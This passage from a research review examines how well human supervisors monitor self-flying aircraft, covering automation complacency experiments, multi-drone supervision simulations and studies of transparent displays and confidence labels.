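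The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated, with manual work at zero, and used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently performance followed that order. Tau is 1 if performance improves at every step, −1 if it worsens at every step and 0 if there is no overall trend. Average tau was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.29 for situation awareness and −0.34 for performance when people had to do the task manually after the automation failed. Workload also tended to fall with more automation, but less clearly.

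The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. Self-flying aircraft go further, since they also carry out the actions they select. If the pattern holds for remote supervision, their supervisors would be in the condition where failures do the most damage.

However, the evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for benefit. The meta-analysis used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The p-values were 0.0005 for routine performance, 0.031 for performance after a breakdown and 0.049 for situation awareness. Two-tailed tests would double these, leaving the benefit highly significant but putting both harms above the usual 0.05 threshold. One-tailed tests are defensible when theory clearly predicts a direction, but the evidence for harm is still inconclusive. Because tau measures the consistency of an ordering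 rather than the size of an effect, it can't be used to estimate how many extra seconds a supervisor would take to respond.

The meta-analysis also doesn't match aircraft that have no manual mode, because its measure of performance after failure was how well people did the task when the automation stopped and they took over again.

### The test in a nuclear plant simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, challenged the lumberjack effect with a much more realistic study, which put expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised system helped them follow procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, and they worked with it at three degrees of automation as well as manually.

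More automation did not make the operators worse at handling a valve that failed to close, and their situation awareness, as the researchers measured it, improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. An earlier experiment on routing uncrewed aircraft also did not fit the model, but the 2014 meta-analysis had already included it.

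The most important objection from Wickens and colleagues is that the valve failed while the computerised procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support system itself stops working or gives bad advice. A more automated support system that still works may well help people deal with a broken valve.

Suppose an engine on CARGO4 loses power and the flight software correctly proposes a nearby airport. The nuclear study gives some reason to think that more automation would not harm the supervisor's response. People concerned about complacency worry most about the case where the software instead proposes an airport the aircraft can't reach, and the study provides very little evidence about whether the supervisor would notice.

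Wickens and colleagues also criticise the measure of situation awareness. It tested whether operators knew which plant parameters were important, not whether they knew the current values. An experienced aircraft supervisor would know that fuel is important during a diversion, but might not know how much CARGO4 has left.

The operators' ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since they reported being more out of the loop with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. That seems reasonable if the question is whether performance got worse, but the ratings could still be an early sign of a problem that did not show up in one valve failure. With only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, the study could also have missed a real effect on performance. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the other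 half of the trade-off. A Bayesian analysis could estimate how strongly the data favour no effect over a harmful one.

The two sides also disagree about what laboratory experiments can predict. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex technological systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, and that researchers should base design principles on observations of complex work instead of deducing performance from experimental results. If they are right, data from students watching four gauges may not apply to a control room at all. But by the same argument, generalising from a nuclear plant to a fleet of aircraft is also risky. Wickens and colleagues accept that their 18 experiments included few real operators in complex settings, and that whether the lumberjack effect applies to real work remains an open question.

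### Can the results be extrapolated to much rarer failures?

The experiments differ from remote supervision in ways that could make people look either worse or better at monitoring than they would be on the job. Many participants were students with little training, and nobody would die if they missed a fault. Professional supervisors should be more motivated and know their system better. But people in a monitoring experiment have good reason to expect a failure, and participants in the 1992 report were explicitly warned that the automation was imperfect. A supervisor on a routine shift has much less reason to expect one.

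Laboratory failures also differ from some aircraft failures. In the 1993 design, the automation failed silently while the "OK" light stayed green, and the participant had ten seconds to respond. Some aircraft failures, such as a frozen position display that looks normal, would be like this. Others would set off an independent alarm or leave several minutes to respond. It would be a mistake to apply the 33% detection rate, or the 50% rate for a single failure, to both kinds.

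The experiments provide almost no evidence about skill decay because they are too short. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people did a task manually for ten minutes, let automation do it for another ten and then resumed manual control. The researchers found no lasting drop in performance after the switch back. This is reassuring about ten-minute breaks, but a remote supervisor might go ten years without handling a particular failure.

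The biggest gap is still the failure rate. Suppose half of people catch a failure that happens once in a 30-minute session, a rate of two per hour. One failure per million hours is two million times rarer, or a little over six tenfold reductions. If each tenfold reduction lowered detection by 5 percentage points, about 18% of people would catch the rarer failure. If each lowered it by 10 points, detection would reach zero at one failure per 50,000 hours. Detection might also stay near 50%, because someone who has seen no failures in half an hour may already be checking about as little as they ever will. We can't tell from the experiments which of these is right, because there is data for only one failure rate and all three fit it.

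It therefore seems reasonable to expect people to monitor highly reliable aircraft less well than less reliable ones, but any specific detection rate would be a guess. Several experiments found worse monitoring with more reliable automation, and none of them gives a reason to expect people to check more carefully once failures become extremely rare. The effect can also appear within half an hour.

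The more reliable aircraft would still have far fewer undetected failures overall, but the problem arises when a company counts its supervisor as a safeguard. If its software fails dangerously once per million hours and the company assumes that the supervisor will catch 90% of those failures, it is claiming only one undetected failure per ten million hours. These experiments don't support a 90% detection rate for silent failures on a busy shift.

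## Simulations of one person supervising several uncrewed aircraft

Most of the laboratory participants watched a few gauges on one simulated aircraft. Researchers have also simulated one person supervising several aircraft, mostly on military missions in which the aircraft fly themselves and the person checks what the software recommends. These tasks resemble remote supervision more than watching gauges does.

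### Dependence over a two-hour mission

In a simulation at the University of Central Florida, 131 undergraduates each supervised four aircraft for two hours. The software chose the routes without error. The students mainly checked its analysis of images the aircraft sent back. For the easier images, they counted green diamonds on a map, with the software's suggested count already highlighted. For the harder ones, they had to tell enemy tanks from very similar friendly tanks, then confirm or reverse the software's recommendation about whether to authorise a strike.

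Each student received 60 images of each kind. A diamond image expired after 30 seconds and a tank image after 20. Counting some smaller jobs, such as answering chat messages and clicking on warning lights, the students had about two tasks a minute. The researchers wanted a low workload that would tire people through boredom.

The recommendations were correct 86.7% of the time for 67 of the students and 60% of the time for the other 64. In each 15-minute block, the researchers measured accuracy (the share of correct decisions), neglect (the share of images the student never opened) and dependence (the share of recommendations the student accepted).

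On the tank images, the students' dependence on the software fell over the two hours, and it fell further for those with the less reliable software. At the start, students accepted more recommendations than the software's accuracy justified, and by the end they accepted too few. Dependence showed no clear trend on the diamond images. If the students had simply become complacent, they would have checked less and accepted more over time. Dependence would have risen towards 100%, and accuracy would have fallen towards that of the software.

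Accuracy on the tank images also got worse. With the less reliable software, it held fairly steady for 45 minutes and then declined. Between 90 and 105 minutes, it was almost two standard deviations below its starting level. With the more reliable software, accuracy was lowest between 75 and 90 minutes, at about one standard deviation below its starting level. Both groups recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because they could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes.

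A little algebra shows why this pattern doesn't fit complacency. Suppose a share R of the recommendations are correct, and a student accepts a share a of the correct ones and a share b of the wrong ones. Then dependence is D = Ra + (1 − R)b. The tank task has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right one, and accuracy is A = Ra + (1 − R)(1 − b). Adding these gives A + D = 2Ra + 1 − R. If R stays the same while accuracy and dependence both fall, then a must fall too, which means that the students were rejecting more and more good recommendations. (This assumes that neither measure counts unopened images, and it ignores slight variations in the software's accuracy between blocks.)

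The larger decline among students whose software was wrong two times in five could be partly a sensible adjustment, since they had good reason to accept fewer recommendations. But a student who adjusted well would have rejected mainly the bad recommendations and become more accurate. The researchers suggested that the students experienced evaluating the software as an extra task and, as they tired, saved effort by ignoring it. This would have been a poor way to save effort, since accepting every recommendation from the software that was right 86.7% of the time would have been easy and fairly accurate.

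More reliable software did make students much more dependent overall, as theories of complacency predict, but well-calibrated trust would have the same effect.

Neglect was about the same in both groups and rose after about 45 minutes. Trust in the software can't easily explain this, because an unopened image received no decision. Falling motivation seems more likely, since the students' ratings of their own engagement dropped by about 1.3 standard deviations. They rated the workload at only 32 out of 100 with the more reliable software and 40 with the less reliable one.

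When Lin and colleagues earlier overloaded people in the same simulator, accuracy fell, neglect rose and people tended to use the automation less. Calhoun and colleagues reported in 2011 that higher levels of automation can instead encourage operators to delegate too much target detection. The Central Florida simulation may have limited this kind of over-delegation by requiring a person to answer every recommendation before anything happened, a requirement that doesn't apply to software that acts by itself.

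### Automation that acts unless someone vetoes it

An experiment at MIT compared software that waits for approval with software that acts unless someone stops it. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four aircraft on a bombing mission. Nine were officers or officer trainees, and nine had some pilot experience. Everyone did two half-hour sessions with unexpected events, such as new threats or changes to the target list. One session had 7 of these events and the other had 13.

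Each participant used one of four levels of decision support. The most basic was a table of times and targets, and the next replaced the table with a coloured timeline. A more automated version of the timeline also predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. At the highest level, management by exception, the software armed and fired the weapons after giving the person up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

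Under management by exception, aircraft spent the least time waiting for human attention, and users understood the current situation best. In the busier session, these users scored significantly higher than people whose software suggested changes, but not significantly higher than people with only the table or timeline.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), which reports the same experiment, states in its summary that management by exception led to more strikes on friendly targets. The evidence for this is very weak. The strikes in the detailed results were on targets that commanders had removed from the mission plan. There were only eight across all four groups, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.878).

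People with the most basic support also made more of these errors than the two middle groups. They armed and fired the weapons themselves, so they can't have been trusting the software to do it. They probably missed or forgot the message cancelling the target, even though it was red and came with a sound. Cummings and Mitchell interpreted the errors under management by exception as a sign of complacency and automation bias, but missing or forgetting the message could explain those errors too.

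Management by exception is still worrying when a wrong action could be disastrous. If a supervisor misses the cancellation of a strike, software that needs approval will not carry it out unless the supervisor makes a second mistake by approving it. Under management by exception, the software will carry out the strike unless the supervisor intervenes, so missing the cancellation is enough. But when an aircraft has to avoid traffic, the supervisor's inaction could be the greater danger, which is why the pilots at NASA's tabletop exercise wanted the aircraft to respond to urgent warnings by itself.

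Mitchell and colleagues also measured something closer to insufficient checking. They divided the time aircraft spent waiting according to whether the supervisor was dealing with the aircraft, it was queueing behind another one, or the supervisor had not noticed that it needed attention. Failure to notice accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. People with more of this delay scored much lower (a correlation of −0.89), although part of that correlation arises because a missed target both added to the delay and lost points.

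The delay from failing to notice did not differ significantly between the levels of automation, but with three people at each level, the experiment could have detected only very large differences.

Some participants neglected aircraft on purpose. When one became overloaded, he concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another participant tried to keep up with all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. The first man was making better use of limited attention, although a researcher who counted glances at each aircraft might have called him complacent. Moray and Inagaki had this kind of case in mind when they objected to inferring complacency from missed events.

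The group whose software suggested schedule changes did worst in the busy session. They kept requesting delays to fix problems far in the future and lost track of what they needed to do for the aircraft at that moment. In an earlier study with up to four aircraft, Ruff and colleagues found that software that proposed actions and waited for consent did better than manual control or management by exception, but their later study found no such advantage. So a general ranking of levels of automation is probably not much use to a designer without details of the display and the task.

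### Four hours with very little to do

The missions described so far kept people fairly busy. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, studied people who had almost nothing to do for four hours. This is probably closer to a night shift with reliable aircraft than the busier missions are. She tested 39 people and got complete data from 30. Each supervised four uncrewed vehicles of different types as they searched for, tracked and destroyed targets. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and only four targets appeared in the whole session.

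Participants sat three to a room, each with a separate mission. They had magazines, snacks, their phones, a spare screen with internet access, and each other's company. They received $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card.

The software prompted people to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, the required work took 1.87% of the session, or about four and a half minutes, but people spent 11.4% of the session working, or about 27 minutes. This hardly depended on how often the software prompted them. They filled the time by creating extra searches and revising plans that didn't need revision.

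People who did more of this extra work tended to find and destroy targets faster, but their vehicles were worse at tracking targets, a task the software did best when left alone. A bored supervisor might therefore cause problems by interfering with a healthy aircraft, as well as by failing to notice a faulty one. These are correlations, though, so people may have intervened more because their vehicles were tracking badly.

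Hart used video to measure attention. People spent 34% of the time focused on the mission, 22% watching it while doing something else, and 44% not watching it. Most of the distraction came from things like phones, email, homework and books. Focused attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

Focused people did somewhat better at finding and destroying targets, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.37, p = 0.056). The best performer was focused for 75% of the session. The second-best was focused for only 45% and spent about two hours arguing about politics with a woman in the room. During the argument, he turned back to his mission about 42 times an hour. She also looked away at those moments, but mostly at a project on her laptop, and she was not among the top performers.

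In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) report that the second-best performer did only 1% worse than the best, and that four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time. They conclude that people can manage distraction by switching attention efficiently.

How well this strategy works depends on how quickly problems develop. Someone who looks 42 times an hour looks about once every 86 seconds. If the looks are evenly spaced and each is enough to spot a problem, that person will catch any problem that can wait two minutes, but only about 12% of those they must notice within ten seconds, the time limit in the 1993 gauge experiment. Periodic looks might be enough in cruise, where many problems develop slowly, but a supervisor would need an alarm for a traffic conflict.

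The strategy also comes from looking back at a few distracted people who did well, while other distracted people did badly. The targets people had to find were a normal part of the mission, so finding them quickly doesn't show that someone would notice the software failing silently.

*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) tested whether alerts could draw distracted people back to the screen. Each participant did one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted a lot, but perhaps inappropriate for those who could stay focused. A company could let software adjust the alerts to each supervisor, but it would need a reliable way to tell whether someone was paying attention.

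Selecting better supervisors looks difficult. In the Central Florida simulation, personality traits such as conscientiousness did not predict performance. In Hart's experiment, regular video gamers were slower to destroy hostile targets or destroyed fewer of them, which she attributed to a need for stimulation. Her experiment had only 30 participants, too few to justify a hiring policy, but the result counts against assuming that gamers would be naturally good at the job.

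### Does the number of aircraft matter?

Civil researchers have mostly asked how many aircraft one person can supervise, a question NASA's Langley Research Center studied in simulations. According to Aerospace America, the supervisors consistently told the researchers that they couldn't monitor several vehicles at once. They could concentrate on one problem at a time and would need automation to handle the routine work on the other vehicles.

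The Langley researchers also showed people static mock-ups of a display with ten vehicles. People worried about the amount of information, and the researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended their presentation, said they firmly indicated that more than four aircraft would be a problem. The passages Aerospace America quotes from the paper are less definite. They don't compare four vehicles with five or six, and people's reactions to a still picture can't establish a limit. One of the researchers, Michael Politowicz, said the limit depends on what the operator has to do and may differ between small drones and air taxis.

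Mitchell and colleagues predicted a clear upper limit on how many aircraft one person can supervise, because so much waiting time came from people not noticing that an aircraft needed them. But all their participants supervised four aircraft, so the experiment couldn't show where the limit lies or how performance changes as the number grows.

Other NASA work suggests that the number of aircraft matters less than the work each one brings. Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-UAS HITL*, noted that performance often gets worse as one person takes on more vehicles, but that the number they can handle depends largely on task load and support from automation. Aptima, which helps run NASA's working group on these operations, reports in its summary *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* (2025) that research has pointed to communication requirements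 rather than the number of aircraft. NASA's report on the group's July 2025 meeting lists a talk on the "Effects (or lack thereof) of N on workload and situational awareness". These are brief, second-hand accounts, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments, but the idea is plausible.

Suppose each of three cargo aircraft needs 20 radio calls an hour, and each call takes 15 seconds. The supervisor would spend 15 minutes of every hour on the radio. With ten delivery drones that each need one such call an hour, the supervisor would spend two and a half minutes.

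Communication could either increase or reduce complacency. It takes attention away from monitoring, and people in the laboratory missed most automation failures when other tasks competed with monitoring. But answering a controller's question about an aircraft also makes the supervisor look at it. A busy radio could therefore lead supervisors to check more often on the aircraft that controllers ask about and less often on the others.

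Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, describe an experiment in which people watch recordings of multi-vehicle operations and try to stay ready to act. The researchers interrupt them with a memory task and, at random moments, ask questions that test their awareness of the situation. This design can measure how well people keep track of several aircraft after an interruption, but not how often they would choose to check on those aircraft during a real shift. Participants know that questions are coming and that watching is their only job, so they may check more often than they otherwise would.

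The closest match to the imagined shift with CARGO4, CARGO7 and CARGO12 is a 2026 simulation by NASA and Wisk, a company developing a self-flying air taxi. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* reports that each supervisor oversaw three aircraft on fixed routes between two airports in the San Francisco Bay Area. The supervisors worked in Wisk's laboratory and talked to air traffic controllers in a NASA control tower simulator, who were also handling conventional traffic. The scenarios included routine flights and contingencies.

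The researchers measured how quickly supervisors answered calls, how long tasks were delayed, and supervisors' situational awareness and perceived workload. AVweb relays an announcement by the two organisations and gives no results or number of participants. It says that they completed the simulation, which does not show that one person can safely supervise three aircraft. The delays could eventually show whether supervisors were slow to notice problems, but a low workload rating would be ambiguous, since Hart's participants had a low workload and spent nearly half their time looking elsewhere.

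### Which simulations measured checking?

| Simulation | People | Vehicles each | Time per person | Errors or events | Main measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central Florida image checking | 131 students | 4 | 2 hours | 8 or 24 wrong recommendations an hour | Dependence, neglect, accuracy, workload |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 12, mostly military | 4 | 1 hour | 7 or 13 unexpected events per half-hour | Delays, wrong strikes, awareness, workload |
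| Hart | 30 with complete data | 4 | 4 hours | 4 targets; a prompt every 10 to 30 minutes | Attention on video, time spent working, performance |
| NASA Langley | Not stated | Several; 10 in mock-ups | Not stated | Not stated | Operators' opinions |
| NASA and Wisk | Not stated | 3 | Not stated | Contingencies, number not stated | Response times, delays, awareness, workload |

None of these simulations both recorded checking directly and set a standard for how much checking was warranted. Hart recorded attention thoroughly but had no such standard, and someone with only four and a half minutes of required work in four hours may not need to watch the whole time. The Central Florida researchers knew exactly which recommendations were wrong but inferred checking from people's answers. Mitchell and colleagues measured the consequences of not noticing. The civil studies mainly measured workload,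 awareness and opinions, so they provide little evidence about complacency, even where they are realistic in other ways.

The Central Florida students received about 4,100 wrong recommendations in roughly 1,050 simulated aircraft-hours, or nearly four per aircraft-hour. Even with that many errors to learn from, their reliance on the software matched its actual accuracy less closely within two hours.

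## Experiments with displays that explain what the autonomy is doing

By the end of two hours, the Central Florida students were rejecting good recommendations along with bad ones. A more transparent display, which explains each recommendation, should help people accept the good ones quickly and catch the bad ones. In repeated experiments with simulated uncrewed vehicles, explanations have usually helped people accept good advice but have done much less to help them reject bad advice. Rejecting bad advice matters more if the supervisor is there to catch rare failures.

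### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use a model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) that sorts the information on a display into three levels. Suppose a storm closes CARGO7's destination and the aircraft proposes diverting to Redfield Airport. Level 1 shows the aircraft's current state and its plan to take a new route to Redfield. Level 2 adds the reasons for the plan, which are that CARGO7 doesn't have enough fuel to wait for the storm to pass and that the only closer airport has too short a runway. Level 3 adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. CARGO7 should land at 02:40 with 45 minutes of fuel left, give or take ten, and there is a 90% chance that the storm stays clear of Redfield.

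An explanation that draws on the same faulty data as the plan will usually agree with the plan. If the software has missed a notice that Redfield's runway is closed, for example, Level 1 gives no hint of the problem. Level 2 gives a faint one, because runway closures don't appear among the factors the software considered, but the supervisor would have to notice the omission or know about the closure from somewhere else. Level 3 might make things worse, since a precise landing time looks reassuring.

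Chen and colleagues don't claim that a display always needs all three levels. A supervisor in a hurry might need only the plan and the predicted outcome. They also didn't expect transparency to raise trust, because seeing how an unreliable system works should make people trust it less. So if people in an experiment trust a transparent system more, that doesn't show that the display is working. They expected workload to rise, since people would have more to read.

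### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) describes an influential early test. Participants directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle with software that offered a preferred plan and a backup for every mission. Each participant worked at three levels of transparency. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that people used the software's advice more accurately when the display was more transparent, without taking longer or reporting more workload. They report the same pattern for a later experiment by Stowers and colleagues. In both experiments, telling people about uncertainty in the environment, such as how fog might affect a vehicle's speed, also seemed to help.

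Showing uncertainty has had mixed effects on how people feel about a display. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that adding it did not raise trust further. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a similar display and found that performance improved when the display showed uncertainty, although usability appeared to fall. A company that chooses displays based on what supervisors like might therefore pick one that they perform less well with.

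Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has produced the most detailed results. In their task, a participant chooses between two vehicles for each mission by comparing arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Percentages show the importance of each factor, and hazards on a map, such as thunderstorms, change the scores. The software recommends one vehicle, and the participant accepts it or picks the other. The most detailed display has a chart showing which hazards the software considered and how much each one changed its calculation. If the software overlooked a thunderstorm, its symbol appears on the map but not on the chart.

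Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people 120 of these missions each. Some used software that was 65% reliable and others 90%, meaning that both its information and its recommendation were right that often. They compared the fullest display with one that showed the software's final scores but not how it had calculated them. In their 2024 experiment, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave 131 students 200 missions with software whose recommendations were right 75% of the time. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, ran two more experiments with software that was right 80% of the time. These later experiments compared the fullest display with one that showed little beyond the recommendation and the importance of each factor.

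| Experiment | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Time for a correct decision | Workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023, 193 people | 88% to 94% | No significant change | 18.0 to 13.5 seconds | 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100 |
| 2024, 64 people who saw no confidence labels | 85% to 91% | 72% to 73% | 11.9 to 10.7 seconds | 4.6 to 4.3 out of 10 |
| 2025, first experiment, 73 people | 88% to 92% | No significant change | No significant change | Not measured separately |
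| 2025, second experiment, 88 people | Significant increase | No significant change | Significantly faster | No significant change |

Each cell compares the less transparent display with the more transparent one. The 2023 experiment used a stricter test for accepting good advice, because participants also had to judge correctly whether the software's information was accurate.

In these experiments, fuller explanations quite consistently made people better at accepting good advice, and often faster, but hardly changed how much bad advice they caught. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of the group's experiments in 2025, they found the same thing, along with lower workload, higher trust and a stronger bias towards agreeing with the software. People probably did learn something from the explanations, because if they had only become more agreeable, they would also have caught less of the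 bad advice.

According to the 2024 paper, greater transparency in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues made people less likely to reject bad advice and worse overall at telling good advice from bad. But reviews covering other kinds of work, including meta-analyses, have generally found that transparency can improve how accurately people use automation without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

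The gains also look smaller compared with what people could do alone. In the 2024 experiment, people who saw no confidence labels chose the right vehicle on about 82% of missions with the basic display and 86% or 87% with the fuller one. In 20 practice missions without any recommendations, the same people had been right 84% of the time. They were still learning during practice, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that the software with the basic display may not have helped them choose better.

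### Whether more reliable software makes explanations less useful

The 2023 experiment is the most relevant to reliable aircraft because it varied the software's reliability as well as how much the display explained. With the less reliable software, people rejected less good advice when the display explained more. With the 90% reliable software, the extra explanation did not help them catch errors. They rejected 67% of the bad recommendations with the less detailed display and 65% with the more detailed one.

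Gegoff and colleagues also emphasise that people with the fuller display rejected 76% of bad recommendations from the less reliable software but only 65% from the more reliable software. They suggest that people looked less closely at the explanations when the software was usually right. The evidence is fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.02 appears to come from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.04. The direct test of whether transparency changed the effect of reliability was not significant (p = 0.12). People using the 90% reliable software saw at most 12 bad recommendations each, so their individual rejection rates are imprecise.

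The researchers also could not tell whether people had ignored the explanations or had read and misunderstood them. They recommended tracking eye movements or hiding information until people asked to see it. Gegoff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, with a simulated swarm of vehicles, that came closer to measuring whether people checked the software's advice. People accepted more advice without verifying it when the software was 90% reliable than when it was 70% reliable, and transparency did not change this.

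### Asking for an explanation

In one part of each of the 2025 experiments, participants could ask for the fuller explanation whenever they wanted it, without losing time and with little extra clutter. They asked for it on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Some participants never asked for it (16% in the first experiment and 24% in the second). Participants' decisions were no more accurate when they could choose than when they had the fuller display all the time.

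People asked for the fuller explanation more often when a mission looked difficult. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of missions where they wanted it at 5.5 out of 10 on average, and the others at 3.9. Raising the stakes made no significant difference, even though participants lost more bonus money for mistakes on high-risk missions.

Reading the explanation only when a decision looks difficult is a poor strategy for catching rare software failures. A diversion around a large storm looks difficult, so a supervisor would probably read the explanation. An ordinary diversion to a familiar airport looks easy, so the supervisor might skip it, even if the software has used yesterday's runway data. The supervisor needs to know how likely the software is to be wrong, which may have little to do with how hard the decision looks.

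The recommendation itself may also discourage people from reading. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students did the vehicle task with and without recommendations. With recommendations, they chose faster and more accurately but were worse at telling whether the information on the screen was accurate. Removing the recommendations would make people scrutinise the data more, but their decisions would be worse. A company could instead occasionally ask supervisors to choose a diversion airport before showing them the software's choice.

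### More realistic tests

A NASA simulation more closely resembled the supervisor's job. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten certified drone pilots to supervise four small aircraft mapping a wildfire. Each pilot completed four trials of about 15 minutes, in which either one aircraft's battery drained too fast or the weather deteriorated for all four aircraft. In half of the trials, the pilots had a software assistant that showed a mission risk score from 0 to 100 and a graph of its recent changes. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a response, such as landing every aircraft, and the pilot could type "why" to see the reason.

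The assistant made no significant difference to performance, workload, awareness or trust. Pilots rated their workload at only 22 out of 100 without the assistant and 21 with it, so there was little room for it to help. With ten participants, the study could detect only large effects, and the researchers described it as exploratory. The pilots seemed to prefer having the assistant, but this is weak evidence that it would help them in an emergency. Because something went wrong in every trial, the simulation also couldn't test whether the assistant would get someone's attention after months of normal flights.

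Experts may get more out of explanations than students do. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers watched software direct traffic in a simulated sector while a display highlighted aircraft as relevant to each decision. The controllers noticed that one program was too cautious about a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one. The speed difference was only 12 knots, which a controller would treat as almost nothing. A student would probably have missed this. However, the researchers had asked the controllers to watch and comment aloud, so the study shows only that experts can find flaws in software when that is their only task.

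### When nobody has to look

Nearly all of these experiments require people to respond to every recommendation. In the vehicle task, a person has to look at the screen and choose before the mission can proceed. A supervisor of reliable aircraft might have no such prompt for hours. Under management by exception, the supervisor doesn't have to read anything before the aircraft carries out its plan, so even a good explanation could go unread. We can't learn from these experiments how often that would happen.

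*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes how trust in the automation changed during about 200 hours of tests of a small aircraft that can fly itself. Two test pilots and three engineers estimated afterwards how much they had trusted the automation at each point. Their trust rose gradually during uneventful cruise. During take-off, a pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the automation, and the pilots relaxed once the aircraft had climbed to a safe height. If supervisors behave similarly, they will probably read explanations during landings and ignore them in cruise. But the crew rated their trust from memory and video, and several of the researchers work for Ribbit, which is developing the system.

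A company could require supervisors to approve every decision, as the experiments do. Whether this helps depends on how often people reject good advice. The accuracy formula for the Central Florida tank images applies here too. If a share R of the recommendations are good, and people accept a share h of the good ones and reject a share c of the bad ones, they are right in a share Rh + (1 − R)c of cases. Accepting every recommendation would be right in a share R of cases, so judging each one is better only if R is below c / (c + 1 − h).

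With the basic display in the 2024 experiment, this limit is about 83%. The fuller display raises it to about 89%, because people reject good advice less often. Transparency therefore keeps human judgement useful at higher levels of reliability, but these are still far below the levels that aircraft need.

This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and on an aircraft they usually aren't. If one recommendation in 10,000 is wrong and people perform as they did with the fuller display, judging every recommendation is worthwhile only if accepting a bad one is at least 1,200 times as bad as rejecting a good one. That could easily be true when accepting the bad one would cause a crash and rejecting a good one would waste ten minutes of fuel, but it is much less plausible for routine reroutes. Real supervisors would also reject good advice far less often once they learned how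 rarely the software was wrong, and they would presumably catch less bad advice too.

### Confidence labels

Software that can estimate when it might be wrong could direct the supervisor's attention to those cases. The 2024 experiment tested a simple version of this. For 67 of the 131 students, each recommendation came with a label rating the software's confidence as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that these meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate.

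People used the labels, but the labels didn't improve performance overall. People accepted more good advice when the software was highly confident (91%, against 87% when it was somewhat confident) but rejected less bad advice (64%, against 74%). They also decided faster, in 10.3 seconds against 12.0. The extra detail in the fuller display didn't change how people responded to the labels.

Participants would have done slightly better by accepting all the highly confident advice, which was right 90% of the time, than by using their own judgement, which was right about 88% of the time. On the somewhat confident advice, their judgement raised accuracy from 60% to about 82%. So the labels showed where a person could help, but the experiment made people judge all the advice.

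A remote supervisor could use confidence labels to decide what to check. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and the software marks 100 as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones. The supervisor now has 100 recommendations to check instead of 10,000, and about one in 12 is wrong, which is often enough for the supervisor to take the checks seriously. The other two errors would be very hard to catch because they wouldn't be marked as doubtful, so the supervisor would have little reason to check them. A frozen sensor that seems to be working could easily cause this kind of error.

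People can also treat a confidence label as an instruction. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealt with ice building up on an aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's continually updated confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice, which was a mistake when the advice was right. Bartlett and McCarley had people use an automated aid to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, and found no benefit from showing the aid's certainty in any of several formats.

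### Alarms and false alarms

A confidence label helps only a supervisor who is already looking at the screen, but an alarm can draw attention back to it. Chen and colleagues use a distinction between *compliance* (acting when an alarm sounds) and *reliance* (taking no precautions while it is silent). People have reason to comply less after false alarms and to rely less after missed failures. The worst combination would be a supervisor who no longer believes the alarm but still takes its silence as proof that nothing is wrong.

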